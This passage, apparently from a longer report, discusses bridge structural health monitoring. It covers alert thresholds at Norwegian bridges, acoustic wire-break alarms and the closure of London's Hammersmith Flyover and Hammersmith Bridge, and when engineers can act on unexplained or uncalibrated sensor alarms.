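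On 5 April 2021, two days before the alerts increased, participants in a meeting discussed a slow tilt in parts of the bridge. The tilt records covered less than a year, so nobody could reliably separate the tilt from the effects of temperature and frost.

Hagen and Andersen later tested whether different alert limits would have given an earlier warning. They used nine quantities, from three sensors in three directions, and set a limit for each from the data for January 2021:

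| Alerts accepted for each quantity | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 9 | 0 | 86 |
| One a week | 36 | 29 | 189 |

Alerts rose clearly in March under both policies. About half of the March alerts came from one sensor in one direction, which could reflect a local change in the structure or a problem with the sensor. The researchers also ran this test knowing what had happened, and they used a single winter month as the baseline. An engineer who received these alerts in March would still have needed a reason to pay for a disruptive inspection.

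In an internal analysis, the Roads Administration estimated that earlier action could have saved more than €10 million at each of two bridges on the E6, Stavå and Badderen. These figures include the costs of delays and detours for road users.

### Confirming an alarm before closing a road

The Hammersmith Flyover in London is a 622 m concrete road bridge with prestressing tendons like those of the Carola Bridge. In 2010 a contractor installed about 300 acoustic sensors on the bridge for its owner, Transport for London (TfL). The sensors' alarms were unusually informative, giving the time of each wire break and its position to the nearest 500 mm. A blind test had verified the positions.

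*Analysis of Structural Health Monitoring Data from Hammersmith Flyover* (Webb, Vardanega and colleagues, 2014) reports that these alarms prompted investigations that led TfL to close the flyover on 23 December 2011. None of the other sensors could confirm the breaks, so engineers had to inspect the tendons directly.

TfL's director of roads also telephoned an outside expert, Burgoyne, late on 22 December, according to an account from the University of Cambridge. At 8:30 the next morning, TfL asked for independent confirmation that it had to close the road without notice. A week later, TfL announced in *Hammersmith flyover to remain closed next week* that the road would stay shut until engineers had completed further tests.

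Even a confirmed list of wire breaks does not show how much strength a bridge has lost, because a broken wire may still carry load away from the break if friction with its neighbours grips it. TfL assumed no such grip between the grouted midspan sections, so breaks along a tendon added up. Webb and colleagues assumed some grip in their own calculation, which was less cautious. The same alarms can therefore lead to different estimates of the danger.

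Hammersmith Bridge, a nearby suspension bridge from 1887, shows how knowing the mechanism can lead to a remedy. The council that owns it closed it to motor vehicles in April 2019 because of tiny fractures in the cast-iron pedestals at its corners. One fracture lengthened during a heatwave in August 2020, and the council then closed the bridge to everyone and stopped boats from passing underneath.

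Official accounts differ on what role the sensors played. Hammersmith and Fulham Council's *133-year-old Hammersmith Bridge closed due to urgent safety concerns* (2020) emphasises round-the-clock monitoring with an extensive sensor network. Richmond Council's *Hammersmith Bridge to be fully closed from today* (2020) reports that inspections during the restoration work found the crack had worsened. Both accounts may be true, but they are weak evidence that an alarm alone prompted the closure.

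Heat had made the fracture worse, so engineers installed equipment to control the temperature of the main suspension chains. According to the British government's *Hammersmith Bridge updates*, the temperature control and further analysis allowed the bridge to reopen to pedestrians, cyclists and boats in July 2021. The river below remained "subject to closure due to alarm activation". Engineers have already studied the hazard and agreed on the response, so an alarm can trigger that closure without a new diagnosis.

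### What owners and researchers ask for

The Norwegian Roads Administration's checklist for new monitoring technology is mostly about decisions, such as who assesses a warning at night, what authority that person has, and which measurements and limits justify costly action. Another item is whether mandatory physical inspections should continue to take precedence over sensor findings. At Stavå that precedence would have been risky, because the first inspection found nothing while the sensors continued to show a serious change.

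The 2026 roadmap by Laflamme and colleagues asks for results in engineering terms, combined with inspection reports, expert judgement and a list of feasible maintenance actions. Its chapter on aircraft adds two demands:

- **Stated uncertainty.** A person needs to be able to weigh the risk of trusting a prediction against the need to keep operating. In the invented example, an explanation was useful at one error rate and harmful at another, so an engineer who didn't know the error rate could not use it safely.
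- **Traceable errors.** After a wrong prediction, engineers need to be able to find out why it happened, both to improve the program and to establish who is liable.

The aircraft chapter also recommends showing users a few key indicators while keeping the full results available. This approach would have worked well at Stavå, where hourly maxima showed the change but only the detailed recordings showed its source. Aircraft engineers have reason to be careful, because many false alarms helped end an earlier period of interest in such monitoring in the 1980s.

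The roadmap calls for human-factors studies to find the best division of work between people and monitoring systems. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* notes that researchers often judge explanations by experts' subjective feedback. For example, a manufacturing study of car-warranty claims by Antwarg and colleagues measured whether people understood why a claim was unusual, but not whether they made better decisions.

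Researchers could run a controlled test in which two groups of engineers receive the same bridge alarms, but only one group receives explanations, and then compare the actions each group chooses. Some of the explanations should be wrong, to show whether engineers notice the error or inspect the wrong part of the bridge.

### When an unexplained alarm is enough

An engineer can act on an unexplained alarm if the response is cheap, easy to reverse and suitable for every likely cause. A short weight restriction often meets these conditions. Stopping a wind turbine for a few hours often does too, which may be why Movsessian lets the operator decide how much accuracy to give up for interpretability.

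If a model predicts that a rail fastener will fail within days, a maintenance crew can replace it without knowing why, because the prediction identifies the part and the deadline. *Shedding Light on Explainable AI* argues instead that such a prediction has limited operational value without an explanation of the contributing factors. The explanation becomes important if the new fastener also fails, because the problem may be in the track beneath it.

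Hagen and Andersen also call for explanations, writing that in bridge monitoring "Detectability is not sufficient alone". Their case supports this for the repair, since a reliable alarm brought an inspector to the bridge but not to the crushed bearing. The case doesn't show that the owner needed an explanation before restricting traffic.

The harder problem with an unexplained alarm is calibration. The 4% limit in the example applies to the probability that damage caused the alarm. This probability depends partly on the false-alarm rate, which an owner can estimate from data recorded while the bridge is healthy. It also depends on how common damage is and how reliably the detector responds to it, and the owner of one sound bridge can measure neither. Owners of many similar bridges could begin to estimate the probability by recording the result of every inspection that follows an alarm, including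 when inspectors find nothing.
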